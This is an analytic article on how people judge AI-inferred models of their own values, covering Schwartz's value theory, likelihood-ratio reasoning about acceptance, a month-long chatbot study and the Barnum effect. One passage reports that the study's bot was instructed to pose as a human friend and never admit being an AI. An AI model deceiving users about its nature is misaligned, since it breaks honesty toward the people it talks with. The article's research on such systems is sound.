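# How people react when shown an AI's model of their own values

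## What it means to show people a model of their values, and what their answer can prove

A value model is a system's representation of what a person holds important, learned from what that person says or does. Platforms have long inferred what matters to people from their messages and clicks to target advertising. Language models now make it easy to do the same with ordinary conversation, and some systems show the result to the person it describes, who then accepts or rejects it. That answer is useful evidence because nobody else knows the person as well, but it doesn't prove the model right or wrong, since people can accept false descriptions of themselves and reject true ones.

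Much of this research uses the theory of psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied people who chatted with a bot for a month and then saw its model of their values. It distinguishes values from beliefs (what someone takes to be true) and preferences (what someone picks over something else).

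Ines, an invented user, has talked to a chat assistant most days for half a year. She prefers the early train and believes that promotions go to people the boss notices, but neither of those is a value. She also rehearsed a promotion pitch with the assistant, rewrote a post about an award four times, and twice asked for a tactful message telling her sister that she would miss a family dinner. The system's summary of her is "Recognition for success matters more to you than looking after the people close to you."

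### How a system learns what someone values

A system could have reached that summary by giving Ines a questionnaire, by watching her choices or by reading her conversations.

A model learned from people's choices depends on its designers' theory of values, whether or not they wrote it down, even though choices look like the most objective source. A calendar app, for example, could log which event Ines keeps whenever two of them clash. But the possible comparisons are endless, so somebody has to decide which clashes are revealing, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that nobody can do this without already having a theory of values. To find out whether someone values integrity, a designer would test truth-telling against kindness, or a promise against pressure to break it. The designer must already understand integrity to know that those are the right tests.

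Conversations provide more material but are harder to analyze. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes a project that built value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments and found that how far two users' values differed was associated with how much they disagreed. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a much smaller study of private messages, in which 18 people shared 79 chat logs and the system built a separate profile for each of their relationships. The system splits each log into conversations wherever two hours pass without a message. A language model then rates each conversation for ten values on a scale from 1 (the person shows the opposite of the value) to 5 (the person shows it strongly), or records "no data" if a value never comes up. In pilot tests without the "no data" option, the model gave low ratings to values that people had not discussed.

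The profile is a weighted average of these ratings. Each conversation has an insight score, for how much it reveals about values in general, and each rating has a confidence score, both from 0 to 100. The weight is

weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight/100) × confidence/100

Suppose Ines's long talk about her promotion gets a 5 for achievement, with insight 100 and confidence 90, and a quick exchange about train tickets gets a 2, with insight 0 and the same confidence. The weights are 0.90 and 0.18, so the weighted average is 4.5, compared with a plain average of 3.5. Koo and colleagues chose the 0.8 partly because pilot participants found that the resulting profiles fitted their own understanding better. This was a sensible way to build the model, but because acceptance shaped it before the main study began, later acceptance is slightly weaker evidence for it.

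### Nineteen values and fifty-seven portraits

Schwartz's 1992 theory had ten values. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, split them into nineteen and tested the new set on 6,059 people in ten countries. The values are arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, while opposite values tend to conflict when someone tries to serve both in one decision. For example, defying authority fits with self-direction but clashes with conformity.

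| Group | Value | What the person seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (thought) | Freedom to develop one's own ideas |
| | Self-direction (action) | Freedom to decide what one does |
| | Stimulation | Novelty and excitement |
| | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| | Power (dominance) | Control over people |
| | Power (resources) | Control over money and goods |
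| | Face | A protected public image |
| Conservation | Security (personal) | Safety close to home |
| | Security (societal) | A stable, safe society |
| | Tradition | The survival of customs or religion |
| | Conformity (rules) | Obedience to laws and duties |
| | Conformity (interpersonal) | Not upsetting others |
| | Humility | A sense of one's own smallness |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (dependability) | Being someone friends can rely on |
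| | Benevolence (caring) | The welfare of those close by |
| | Universalism (concern) | Justice and equality for everyone |
| | Universalism (nature) | Protection of the environment |
| | Universalism (tolerance) | Understanding of people unlike oneself |

The groups of values overlap somewhat. Hedonism partly belongs to self-enhancement, and face and humility each fall on a boundary between groups. The summary of Ines ranks achievement above benevolence (caring), which belongs to an opposing group in the theory.

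The matching questionnaire, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire or PVQ-RR, has 57 items, three for each value. Respondents rate the values indirectly, by reading one-sentence portraits of other people, such as "It is important to her to care for nature", and marking how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Some people mark everything high, so Yun and colleagues subtract each person's average over all 57 items from that person's score on each value. If Ines averages 4.2 overall, marks the achievement portraits 4, 4 and 5 and the caring portraits 6, 6 and 5, her achievement score is about 0.1 above her own average and her caring score about 1.5 above it. Her answers therefore rank caring above achievement, the reverse of the chat assistant's model of her.

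How much a mismatch should count against the assistant depends on the value, because the questionnaire is good but measures some values more reliably than others. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch) tested it on 53,472 people. Fifteen of the nineteen values came out reliably in nearly every group, two more did in most groups, and the other two often did not. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) recovered all nineteen among 9,590 Chinese respondents. In the sample behind *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, internal reliability, which reaches 1 when answers to the items for a value are perfectly correlated, ranged from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for universalism (nature). A system's disagreement with someone's humility score may therefore reflect measurement error.

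### "Is this you?" and "do you stand by this?"

Ines reads the summary, winces, and says it describes her. This is acceptance, which means saying that the description fits. The assistant then offers to arrange her calendar accordingly, with work events first. She firmly refuses and says she has been trying to stop living like that. She has withheld endorsement, which means saying on reflection that one stands by the values described and wants them acted on. A designer who recorded only her first answer would conclude that the model had passed and would put work first in her calendar.

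People can also reject a description of their values as inaccurate while coming close to endorsing it. If Ines is told that protecting nature is among her priorities, she might object that this can't be right because she flies twice a month, then add that she wishes it were and would like help living up to it. *Positive Identity as a Positive Youth Development Construct* sets out the psychologist Tory Higgins's distinction between the actual self, the ideal self that someone would like to be, and the ought self that someone feels a duty to be. The question "Is this you?" is about the actual self, but people can easily answer about the other two instead, so Yun and colleagues told their participants to fill in the questionnaire according to who they are, not who they would like to be.

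The philosopher Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, separates endorsing an attitude as reasonable from endorsing it as a reason for action. Killmister's example is Sally, who endorses her fear of flying only in the second sense. She thinks the fear is irrational but still treats it as decisive when she plans a holiday, and drives. If a travel assistant told her "avoiding planes matters to you", she would agree with the description and with booking a car, but she would deny that the fear makes sense. The question "Do you stand by this?" doesn't separate the two kinds of endorsement, so a single answer from someone like Sally is hard to interpret. Philosophers also disagree about whether endorsement should be decisive.

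### What would make the model correct

An answer can only be evidence for something, and "the model is correct" has at least three meanings in this research.

A person's agreement may mean that the model matches what they report independently. Koo and colleagues tested this by asking participants, before they saw any output, whether they showed more of some value towards one contact than towards another. Excluding neutral replies, participants' answers matched the direction the system had found in 71.2% of cases, compared with about half expected from guessing. The researchers drew the questions from the largest differences the system had found for each person, so the result is weak evidence of its accuracy on subtle ones. Asking first was a strength of the design, because participants who had already seen their profiles might have partly repeated them. One participant found that parts of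 his profile were the opposite of his earlier answers, but after reading the conversations behind those parts, he decided that he couldn't dispute the system's logic. He may have learned something about himself or simply been persuaded by the annotations, and his acceptance doesn't show which.

Or it may mean that the model predicts what the person will choose. By that test, the assistant does better than Ines's questionnaire if she keeps the work event in seven of her next ten clashes. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) cites economists' distinction between stated preferences, which lean towards ideals and socially desirable answers, and revealed preferences, which show up in choices made under constraints and trade-offs. But those constraints can also hide a person's values. Ines may go to the work dinner because her rent is due, and a model that attributed her choice to a love of recognition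 would predict it perfectly for the wrong reason.

The third meaning is that the person endorses the model on reflection. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe people as having layers of preference, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and note that when the layers conflict, it is unclear which has authority. They propose judging a course of events by the preferences the person ends up with. That would take Ines's second thoughts into account. It would also give whatever shaped those thoughts some influence over the verdict, and *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which builds a system that guides people through reflective dialogue, starts from the premise that preferences in new situations form during reflection.

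So the same sentence about Ines matches her calendar but contradicts her questionnaire and her considered judgement. It would help to know which of her answers reflect genuine preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists signs of a genuine preference: it stays stable over time, survives a change of wording, predicts actual choices and is consistent with related attitudes. A quick "yes, that's me" does not test for any of these.

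### The answer as a diagnostic test

Once a standard is fixed, the person's answer works like a medical test. A positive result means something only if sick people get it more often than healthy people do. Let h be the hit rate, the share of correct descriptions that people accept, and f the false-acceptance rate, the share of incorrect descriptions that people accept. The likelihood ratio of an answer is how much more probable that answer is if the description is correct than if it is incorrect:

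- acceptance: h / f
- rejection: (1 − h) / (1 − f)

The odds after the answer that the model is correct equal the odds before the answer multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The next two examples are invented, and both start from a 50% chance that the model is correct. In the first, users are agreeable, with h = 0.9 and f = 0.8. Of 100 people who see a correct description, 90 accept it, and of 100 who see an incorrect one, 80 accept it. Of the 170 acceptances, 90 are of correct descriptions, so a yes raises the chance that the model is correct from 50% to 53%. Of the 30 rejections, 10 are of correct descriptions, so a no changes the chance more, lowering it from 50% to 33%.

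Picky users might have h = 0.5 and f = 0.1. They would accept 50 of the correct descriptions and 10 of the incorrect ones, so a yes raises the chance that a description is correct to 83%. They would reject 50 correct and 90 incorrect ones, so a no lowers that chance to 36%. Acceptance is the stronger evidence here because h and f add up to less than 1. If they add up to more than 1, rejection is stronger. Both results assume that h is larger than f.

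The agreeable users accept 85% of everything they see, and the picky ones accept 30%. A company that advertised the 85% figure would sound far more convincing but have much weaker evidence. An approval rate alone can't separate h from f. To learn f, researchers have to show people descriptions the researchers know are wrong, and the choice of description matters because a profile turned upside down is easier to spot than a near miss. Koo and colleagues reach the limit of this method with very small differences between relationships. If the system detects a difference and the person doesn't, the system has either picked up something the person isn't aware of or fitted noise, and the person can't tell which. For differences that small, h and f converge, so the person's answer provides no evidence.

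The probability after an answer also depends on how likely the model already was to be correct. If other evidence had made it 90% likely, a no from the agreeable users would lower that only to 82%. Repeated answers can also be weaker evidence than they seem. Nineteen yeses, one per value, would raise the probability that a whole profile is correct from 50% to 90%, even with the agreeable users' weak ratio, but only if each yes were independent evidence. They may not be, because someone who says yes to anything would also give nineteen yeses.

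None of these h and f values come from data. Real values vary with the wording, the person and the setting. People accept a description vague enough to fit almost everyone, whether or not the system learned anything about them (the Barnum effect), and a person who feels pushed may reject even an accurate description (reactance, the motive to restore a threatened freedom). We therefore can't tell how much a yes or a no proves until an experiment shows what changes h and f, and whether it moves them in the same direction or in opposite directions.

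## Twenty people see what a chatbot inferred about their values

Yun and colleagues came close to measuring both a hit rate and a false-acceptance rate. Their twenty participants chatted with a bot for about a month, then saw three things AI had made from the chats: a graph of their topics, answers in their voice to hard questions, and a chart of their values with a reason for every score. Participants judged some of the material blind, and some of it was deliberately false. By the end of the study, thirteen of the twenty were convinced that AI can understand human values.

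### A month of chatting with Day

The bot, Day, ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a language model Anthropic released in 2025. Its instructions told it to act as a close friend who eats, sleeps, gets bored and never admits to being an AI. Each participant had to hold at least eight conversations of five minutes or more, but they talked for 3.3 hours on average and sent about 159 messages over 24 days. They also filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire as a baseline and wrote three questions they would ask to find out whether someone could become a friend. For example, P18 (participants are numbered P1 to P20) wanted to know how people make up with someone they have wronged.

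The researchers wanted values to come up naturally, so Day's basic instructions didn't mention them. But before each session, a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the earlier chats and wrote a conversation strategy for Day. One version of its instructions told it to look for the person's "core motivations, fears, values". The chats therefore probably contained more about values than Ines's chats with her assistant about trains and promotions.

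Yun and colleagues recruited participants through friends and professional contacts, and paid them about $84 each. The group covered fifteen cultural identities, but everyone was in their twenties, with an average age of 23, and many were starting a degree or a career or moving to another country. People at that stage may hold their values less firmly than older people do, and people who know the researchers may judge their system more kindly. With twenty participants, one person's answer changes any percentage by five points.

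### Eighteen people accept the graph

The interview lasted about 90 minutes and began with the graph. The graph placed each person's topics, about 110 on average, around six areas of life such as work and leisure, and coloured them from red to green according to how negative or positive the person had sounded. Clicking on a topic opened the messages behind it and the AI's reasoning. Participants found "cheap chicken recipes" and a "Taylor Swift obsession" among their topics, and P7 exclaimed that the ones about people in her life were all correct. In a survey at the end, 18 of the 20 agreed that the graph was accurate. On average, participants rated their agreement that it accurately represented their values at 3.95 out of 5.

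This is a high approval rate, but it's hard to know what participants were approving, because most of the graph is a record of what they typed. Ines's graph would include her promotion, her post about the award and her sister's dinner, and she could confirm all three without agreeing that recognition matters more to her than family. Several participants made this distinction themselves. P7 said that if she kept talking about her job, the AI's impression of her could only come from her job, and P16 compared the graph to the moon, which always shows us the same side.

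Nobody saw a false graph, so the eighteen may simply have agreed with whatever they were shown. Seventeen of the twenty worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles, so many who accepted their graph were still uneasy about who might use it.

### People approved of much cruder systems too

Twelve years earlier, IBM researchers had shown people a computer's estimate of their values. *KnowMe and ShareMe* (Gou, Zhou and Yang, 2013) describes KnowMe, a system that sorted the words in an employee's latest 200 tweets into categories and used them to score the employee's personality, needs and five broad values. The 256 employees who completed the study took standard tests of the same traits and rated how well KnowMe's profile matched their view of themselves.

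KnowMe's scores for individual traits correlated only weakly with the test results, at 0.05 to 0.2. Even at 0.2, one set of scores accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other. Employees still rated the match at 3.13 out of 5 for values and 3.4 for personality, where 3 meant "somewhat". So users can, on average, find a system somewhat accurate even when its scores are nearly useless for telling people apart on a trait.

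With all participants included, none of the correlations between KnowMe's scores and the tests passed the usual threshold for significance. KnowMe's best-known result is Gou and colleagues' report that the scores correlated significantly with the tests for over 80% of participants. They combined the traits of each type and ranked participants by how well their two sets of scores matched. Starting with the best matches, they added people until the correlation was no longer significant, which happened at 80.8% of participants for personality and 98.2% for values. Sorting people this way would produce a well-matched group even if the scores were noise.

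One employee called the values part of the profile "totally wrong" because they had always felt open to change. Given those correlations, the employee could easily have been right. But the objection was based on the employee's self-image, and the average employee, who also had a self-image, found the profile somewhat accurate.

Two years later, the psychologist Jeffrey Warshaw and colleagues interviewed people about a similar system for *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?* (2015). The system used the same five values and also worked from categories of words. According to *You Are What You Post*, an article in the local newspaper Good Times, they recruited 18 volunteers from a company in the San Francisco Bay Area and gave them a profile based on their Facebook posts or tweets, with a written summary of their most distinctive traits. All but one agreed that it had captured their personality.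 Some had used their accounts only for work and others rarely posted, and one said, "I guess I'm a little shocked that it works so well."

The volunteers could edit their profiles, but they felt unqualified to change much because they trusted what Warshaw and colleagues called the "expert" algorithm. This matters for any product that treats an unedited profile as approved. If Ines leaves her assistant's summary alone, she may agree with it, or she may trust the system's judgment over her own. Sharing a profile is also a poor sign of approval. Good Times reported that ten of 17 volunteers shared theirs in a mock job application, and that some feared refusing would look like hiding something.

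### Answers written in their own voice

The second part of the interview improved on these studies by including decoys. Participants read AI-written answers to five questions: one about wealth, one about whether a thriving society needs strong communities or individual freedom more, and three they had written themselves. Each question had four unlabelled answers, and participants rated how much each answer was like them on the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 6.

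| What the AI based the answer on | Wealth | Community or freedom | Own questions | Overall "alignment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 | 77% |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 | 73% |
| Random questionnaire scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 | 51% |
| The opposite of the person | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 35% |

Yun and colleagues calculated the percentages in the last column by subtracting 1 from the average rating and dividing by 5. The percentages therefore don't show how many answers were right. A score of 77% is an average rating of about 4.9, and the 51% for random answers means that people rated them near the middle of the scale.

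People clearly preferred the chat-based answers to the opposite ones, and some recognised the opposites at once. P13 called one "a pretty good dream ... for someone else." But the two kinds of answer also differed in style. In one published example, the chat-based answer about community began "Hmm, that's a tough one", while the opposite answer included "I would posit that individual liberty". Someone who texts casually could reject the second on tone alone. The researchers asked for a single rating of style and position because people in pilot tests judged the two together anyway. Some of the gap between 77% and 35% may therefore reflect style rather than values.

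Participants could also give a high rating to an answer that was factually wrong. One of P16's own questions asked for a person's Myers-Briggs type, a popular four-letter personality label. The chat-based answer was INFJ, an introverted type. P16 considers herself an ENFJ, an extravert, but she rated the answer 6 out of 6 because she thought it was a fair guess for Day, who had only met her in a chatroom. Her rating was a reasonable judgement of how well the AI had used its evidence, but a designer who took it as confirmation would have recorded the wrong personality type.

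A participant could also rate both an answer and its opposite highly. P6 laughed when he found he had given a 6 to both the chat-based answer and the opposite one. He said the two didn't contradict each other and had brought out different things he believed.

The fairest comparison is between the answers based on the person's questionnaire and those based on random scores. In both cases the AI had nineteen numbers and no chat history, so it couldn't copy the person's way of writing. The main difference was whether the numbers belonged to the person, which makes the random answers good decoys and allows a rough estimate of h and f.

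Yun and colleagues report averages and standard deviations, but not the share of answers that people accepted. If a rating of 4 or more counts as acceptance and the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, people would have accepted about 82% of the answers based on their own scores (h) and 53% of those based on random scores (f). The likelihood ratio is then about 1.5 for acceptance and 0.39 for rejection. If an answer had a 50% chance of coming from the person's own values, acceptance would raise that chance to 61% and rejection would lower it to 28%.

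These estimates come from only a hundred ratings of each kind, and a stricter cutoff would change them. They suggest that people can tell their own values from random ones, but not reliably, and that a rejection is more informative than an acceptance. Random answers passed so often partly because they were pleasant and general enough to suit many people. By the same method, people would have accepted only about a quarter of the opposite answers. If the researchers had used only opposites as decoys, acceptance would have looked like much stronger evidence than it is.

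### Fifteen people choose their own chart

For the last part of the interview, Gemini 2.5 Pro had read each person's chats and filled in the 57-item questionnaire as if it were that person. Participants then made three blind choices between charts of the nineteen values:

1. the chart from their own questionnaire or a reversed copy of it
2. the AI's chart or a reversed copy of it
3. the chart from their own questionnaire or the AI's chart

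The researchers reversed a chart by flipping every score around the person's average, so a value two points above the average moved to two points below it.

Yun and colleagues report results only for the third choice. They don't give the number of people who picked a reversed chart in the main text or the appendices, though those numbers would have been the most useful in the study. The first choice would have shown whether people can read these charts, and the second would have tested the AI's model directly. If 19 of 20 people had preferred the AI's chart to its reverse, we would know that the model had at least got the broad direction right, though it could still have contained finer errors. If only 11 had, we would doubt that it had learned much.

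In the third choice, 15 people preferred the chart from their own questionnaire and five preferred the AI's. If everyone had guessed, 15 or more would have picked their own chart about 2% of the time. The count is slightly uncertain because the researchers list P13 among the 15 but also quote him laughing that the AI's chart was "even better than the one based on my survey". If P13 belongs with the other five, the split is 14 to 6, and guessing would produce 14 or more about 6% of the time.

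Even if the 15 were a firm result, it would not show that the questionnaire was right and the AI wrong. Each person answered the questionnaire and chose a chart with the same blind spots. If Ines rates caring above achievement because that's how she likes to see herself, she'll probably recognise and choose the chart that puts caring first. Her choice would show that she sees herself consistently, but it would be evidence against the AI's chart only to the extent that she sees herself accurately.

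The people who chose the AI's chart mostly blamed the questionnaire. P2 admitted she had misread some of the questions. P5 thought Koreans like her tend to pick answers in the middle, and that she would answer more boldly a second time, "like the AI did". P14 said the AI had done best on the questions where his own answer would have been "it depends". But P16 preferred her own chart, because Day had seen only small parts of her in a month.

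A person's priorities may also change a little between the questionnaire and the choice. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that discussing a dilemma with a language model temporarily shifted people towards personal values, such as achievement and independence, and away from social ones. The model in that study presented both sides and left the decision to the person, whereas Day had far more time with its users and was free to give opinions.

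### How close the AI's ratings came

Yun and colleagues also compared the AI's questionnaire answers directly with the participants' own. The AI gave the same rating 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time.

The AI clearly did better than chance. Someone who picked among the six ratings at random would match a person's own rating 17% of the time. If people's own ratings were evenly spread, the guesser would come within one point 44% of the time, because 16 of the 36 possible pairs of ratings are at most one point apart.

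But uniform guessing is a very weak baseline. Most people say that forming their own opinions is important to them, so a program that gave everyone a 5 on that item would usually be close without reading any messages. To show that it had learned about individuals, the AI would have to beat a program that assigned everyone the typical profile of a 23-year-old. The study does not include that comparison.

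It does report weighted kappa, which deals with part of the problem. This statistic compares the agreement between two sets of ratings with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each rating. It penalises large misses more than small ones. Zero means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For self-direction (thought), the AI came within one point 74.6% of the time, but kappa was 0.01, so its ratings barely distinguished people who valued independent thinking more from those who valued it less. For humility, it came within one point only 58.7% of the time, but kappa was 0.48, the highest of any value. The average across all nineteen was about 0.25.

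The low figures partly reflect inconsistency in people's own answers. Their answers to the three items on independent thinking had an internal reliability of only 0.18, and no system can predict answers that are mostly noise. The participants also filled in the questionnaire only once, so we don't know how closely they would have matched their own answers a month later. The percentages for each value only work out if there were 63 answers per value, or three from each of 21 people, but the study had twenty participants.

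### When a reason changes someone's mind

After the blind choices, participants learned which chart was which and could read the AI's reason for each of its 57 ratings. The reasons were in the first person and imitated the participant's way of writing, in some cases in Korean or Chinese. These are some of the items where the AI and the person disagreed:

| Participant | What the item says is important | Own rating | AI's rating | Reaction |
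|---|---|---|---|---|
| P6 | A secure and stable country | 5 | 2 | Gave up his own rating |
| P9 | Caring for nature | 5 | 2 | Thought the AI had a point |
| P14 | Caring for nature | 6 | 2 | Thought the AI had missed an obvious clue |
| P1 | Being wealthy | 5 | 2 | Laughed at the evidence |
| P19 | Power to make people do what one wants | 2 | 5 | Found the rating far too high |
| P10 | Never being shamed | 3 | 6 | Said she didn't care what others think |

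P6 had said that a secure and stable country was important to him. The AI inferred otherwise, explaining in P6's voice that this was "not really something I think about". P6 read it and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." But the subject had never come up in his chats with Day. The AI had treated his silence as a sign that he didn't care, and he accepted the conclusion.

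Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than its evidence warrants. P6 may have been right to change his mind, since people do tick 5 for national security just because it sounds sensible. But the AI could have written the same sentence for anyone who hadn't mentioned the subject, including a committed patriot. If a patriot would find it about as convincing as P6 did, the likelihood ratio of a yes is close to 1, and P6's change of mind is little evidence of how much he values national security.

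P3's case is better evidence because he rated the same item 5 without seeing the AI's answer, which was also 5. Koo and colleagues similarly asked people about their relationships before showing them any profiles. The AI's explanation drew on P3's interest in a strategy game about war, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. He was impressed that it hadn't gone up to 6, because he had also talked about the horrors of flag-waving, but his praise adds little to the evidence.

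P6 changed his mind about money too. He said he had been "self-counseling" over his choice to do a PhD, and that a wish to be rich "kind of leaks through in my chat". This concession deserves more weight than the one about his country, because he could reread the messages behind it and dispute them. He still can't be sure that the AI didn't talk him into it. In the blind choice, before he had read any reasons, he preferred the chart from his own questionnaire.

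P17 and P2 deferred to the AI for a different reason. After reading the AI's explanations, P17 decided that some of the disagreements came from his misunderstanding the questions. P2 asked the interviewer what "power over resources" meant, then said she would have answered as the AI did if she had understood it. A misread question is much easier to confirm than a hidden wish, since anyone can reread the wording. But P2 and P17 reread the questions after seeing how the AI had interpreted them. It would have been better to clarify the wording and have them answer again before showing them the AI's explanations.

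Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may have inflated acceptance. They suggest showing reasons for and against each inference, along with the AI's uncertainty and the original messages. That would probably help with P6's rating of 2 for country, because an honest reason against it would be "you never discussed this". But explanations don't always increase acceptance. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) found that showing people how an emotion-detection system worked made some think it more accurate and others less.

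### Why people said no

The AI's explanations put off some participants, including P1. The AI had inferred that being wealthy didn't matter much to him, partly because he had eaten a cheap but good kebab for lunch. "Why is this related to wealth?" he asked. "It feels super forced." He didn't need any special self-knowledge to see that the kebab proved nothing. The rating could still have been correct, but P1's objection has some independent support, because the AI was unreliable about wealth in general. The AI's answers to the three questionnaire items on wealth were so inconsistent that their internal reliability was negative, at −0.12.

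P14 also complained about evidence, but he thought the AI had missed some. He had talked about meditation, which he felt had a lot to do with nature, and was surprised that the AI hadn't made the connection. The connection isn't obvious, since many people meditate indoors. P14 already knew that he cared about nature, which was better evidence than the meditation. His "no" suggests that the rating was too low, but it doesn't show that the AI reasoned badly from what it had.

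Other people objected to the strength of a rating. P12 said of one, "it's a good try, but 6 is not the number I'd give." P19 had enjoyed playing psychologist with Day and provoking it to see how it would react, and the AI took this as a sign that he strongly wanted power over people. He thought the AI's reason sounded like something he would write, but that the rating was far too high. A button for "wrong" would record both objections the same way, although correcting P12's rating might not change the order of his values, while correcting P19's would turn a driving motive into a minor one. Unlike P1's objection, P19's denial might well have come from someone the AI had rated correctly, since few people like to be told that they want power over others.

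Some disagreements came from the questionnaire's wording. P16 struggled with the item about a "secure and stable" country because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican, and she wanted society to be energetic. Several participants said that changing a single word would have changed their answer. When a person and an AI disagree about an item like this, they may be answering different questions, so the disagreement is weak evidence that either is wrong. It would be a mistake to retrain a value model on P16's answer before finding out how she read the item.

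Self-image is harder to deal with. P9 had given caring for nature a 5, and the AI had given it a 2. She thought the 2 was fair in a way: "I do care for nature a lot ... but I'm not doing much". She still said she cared, but she agreed with the AI that what she talked about and did showed little sign of it. Whether the 2 was correct depends on which standard we use. It may predict how P9 will spend her weekends better than her own 5 does, but it may be a worse guide to what she would want an assistant to help her with.

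P10's disagreement could belong under evidence or self-image. She had told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. The AI concluded from this, with 95% confidence, that never being shamed was extremely important to her. She gave it a 3 and said she didn't really care what other people thought of her. Yun and colleagues agree with her and argue that the AI confused private shame with concern for public image. P12 had noticed the same confusion in his own results.

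However, the AI's reason for P10 also mentioned her people-pleasing and her worry that others would be disappointed in her or find her dramatic, which are concerns about what other people think. P10 may have been correcting a real mistake, or she may have been describing the person she would like to be. Across all participants, the AI's ratings for face, the value that covers shame and public image, barely agreed with people's own (kappa was 0.07), which makes a mistake by the AI more likely. But kappa also depends on the self-reports, so if many people play down their fear of being shamed, it would be low even if the AI had read them correctly.

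## Personality profiles: generic, true and reversed

Psychologists tested how people respond to descriptions of themselves decades before chatbots existed, mostly with personality profiles. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes the most famous of these experiments, in which 39 students received the same personality description, each believing it was theirs alone. On average, they rated it 4.3 out of 5. This result suggests that most of Yun and colleagues' participants might also have approved of a false graph of their topics.

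### Thirty-nine copies of one sketch

The clinical psychologist Bertram Forer met a graphologist in a nightclub. The graphologist, who read character from handwriting, cited clients' agreement with the readings as proof that the method worked. Forer replied that a psychologist could get just as much agreement blindfolded.

Forer demonstrated this on his own students. He had told his introductory class about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a questionnaire about the hobbies, reading, job duties and secret hopes of one's ideal person, and they asked to take it. A week later each student got a typed sketch with their name on it. The sketches were all identical, and most of their thirteen statements came from a newsstand astrology book. Forer handed them out on the day of a quiz, so he could seat students two places apart without arousing suspicion and keep them from seeing each other's sketches.

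The students rated the questionnaire and the sketch from 0 to 5, then marked each statement true, false or uncertain. Thirty-four of the 39 gave the sketch a 4 or a 5. They accepted 10.2 of the thirteen statements on average, but some statements did much better than others:

| What the statement attributed to the student | True | False | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tendency to be self-critical | 38 | 0 | 1 |
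| Occasional serious doubts about decisions | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| A liking for some variety and a dislike of restrictions | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| Insecurity behind a disciplined exterior | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| Sociability at some times and reserve at others | 34 | 1 | 4 |
| Problems with sexual adjustment | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Some unrealistic aspirations | 12 | 9 | 18 |

Forer then asked who thought the test had done a good job, and nearly every hand went up. He read out the first statement and asked who had something similar on their sketch. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing.

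The students' ratings of the questionnaire were even less informative than their ratings of the sketch. Students who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but ratings of the questionnaire were not significantly related to the number of statements accepted. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4. A company that asks users whether its value model works could similarly get a favourable answer from people who would dispute most of their profile. Forer concluded that overall verdicts are more misleading than judgements of single statements.

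Three weeks later, Forer asked the students to write down from memory the ratings they had given. Of the sixteen students present who had given the sketch a 5, eight remembered a lower rating. Nobody in the class remembered a higher rating than they had given. Forer thought these eight were protecting their self-esteem after being fooled. Because remembered ratings can change, researchers who want to know whether someone accepted a profile should record the answer immediately.

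### Why nearly everyone said yes

Forer used the term "personal validation" for asking people to confirm their own profiles. He thought it failed because nearly everyone has nearly every trait to some degree. Being somewhat self-critical doesn't set one student apart from others, just as having two eyes doesn't set one vertebrate apart. In his view, people differ in how strong each trait is and how it ranks against their other traits.

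*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed the dozens of experiments that followed. The effect is named after P. T. Barnum, the circus owner whose formula was to have a little something for everybody. Several things produce the effect, and most Barnum profiles use more than one of them.

Many of the statements are true of most people. Ines's assistant could tell her "You care about the people close to you" without having read anything she typed, and she would agree, as would most other users.

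Other statements are double-headed, meaning they cover both possibilities. One of Dickson and Kelly's examples is "you are generally cheerful and optimistic but get depressed at times". Cheerful people can agree with the first half and gloomy people with the second. Double-headed statements about values would be especially easy to write, because most people want several things that conflict. Ines would probably accept "You want recognition, but you never lose sight of your family", but it wouldn't help a calendar app choose between a work dinner and her sister's dinner.

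Vague wording has a similar effect, since readers supply the meaning themselves. They also tend to look for examples that fit. The psychologist Davies found this confirmation bias in people judging descriptions of themselves, and they rated a description as more accurate when more of their thoughts supported it. This is a correlation, and an accurate description would also bring more supporting thoughts to mind. But if the bias does raise ratings, it strengthens the case for Yun and colleagues' proposal to show users reasons against each inference as well as reasons for it.

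People also accept a profile more readily when it flatters them. In a 1955 study by the psychologist Norman Sundberg, the most accepted descriptions contained five times as many favourable statements as unfavourable ones, compared with twice as many in the least accepted descriptions. Later researchers varied how favourable the descriptions were, and nearly all of them found that people accepted the flattering version more. The effect of flattery is hard to isolate, though, because changing "you are reliable" to "you are unreliable" makes the statement less pleasant but also true of fewer people. And flattery can't be essential, because 35 of Forer's 39 students agreed that they were insecure inside.

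Dickson and Kelly cite a 1965 experiment in which students with a strong need for approval were more willing than others to accept favourable descriptions of themselves and less willing to accept unfavourable ones. Among users like these, a value model's acceptance rate would depend heavily on how flattering it was.

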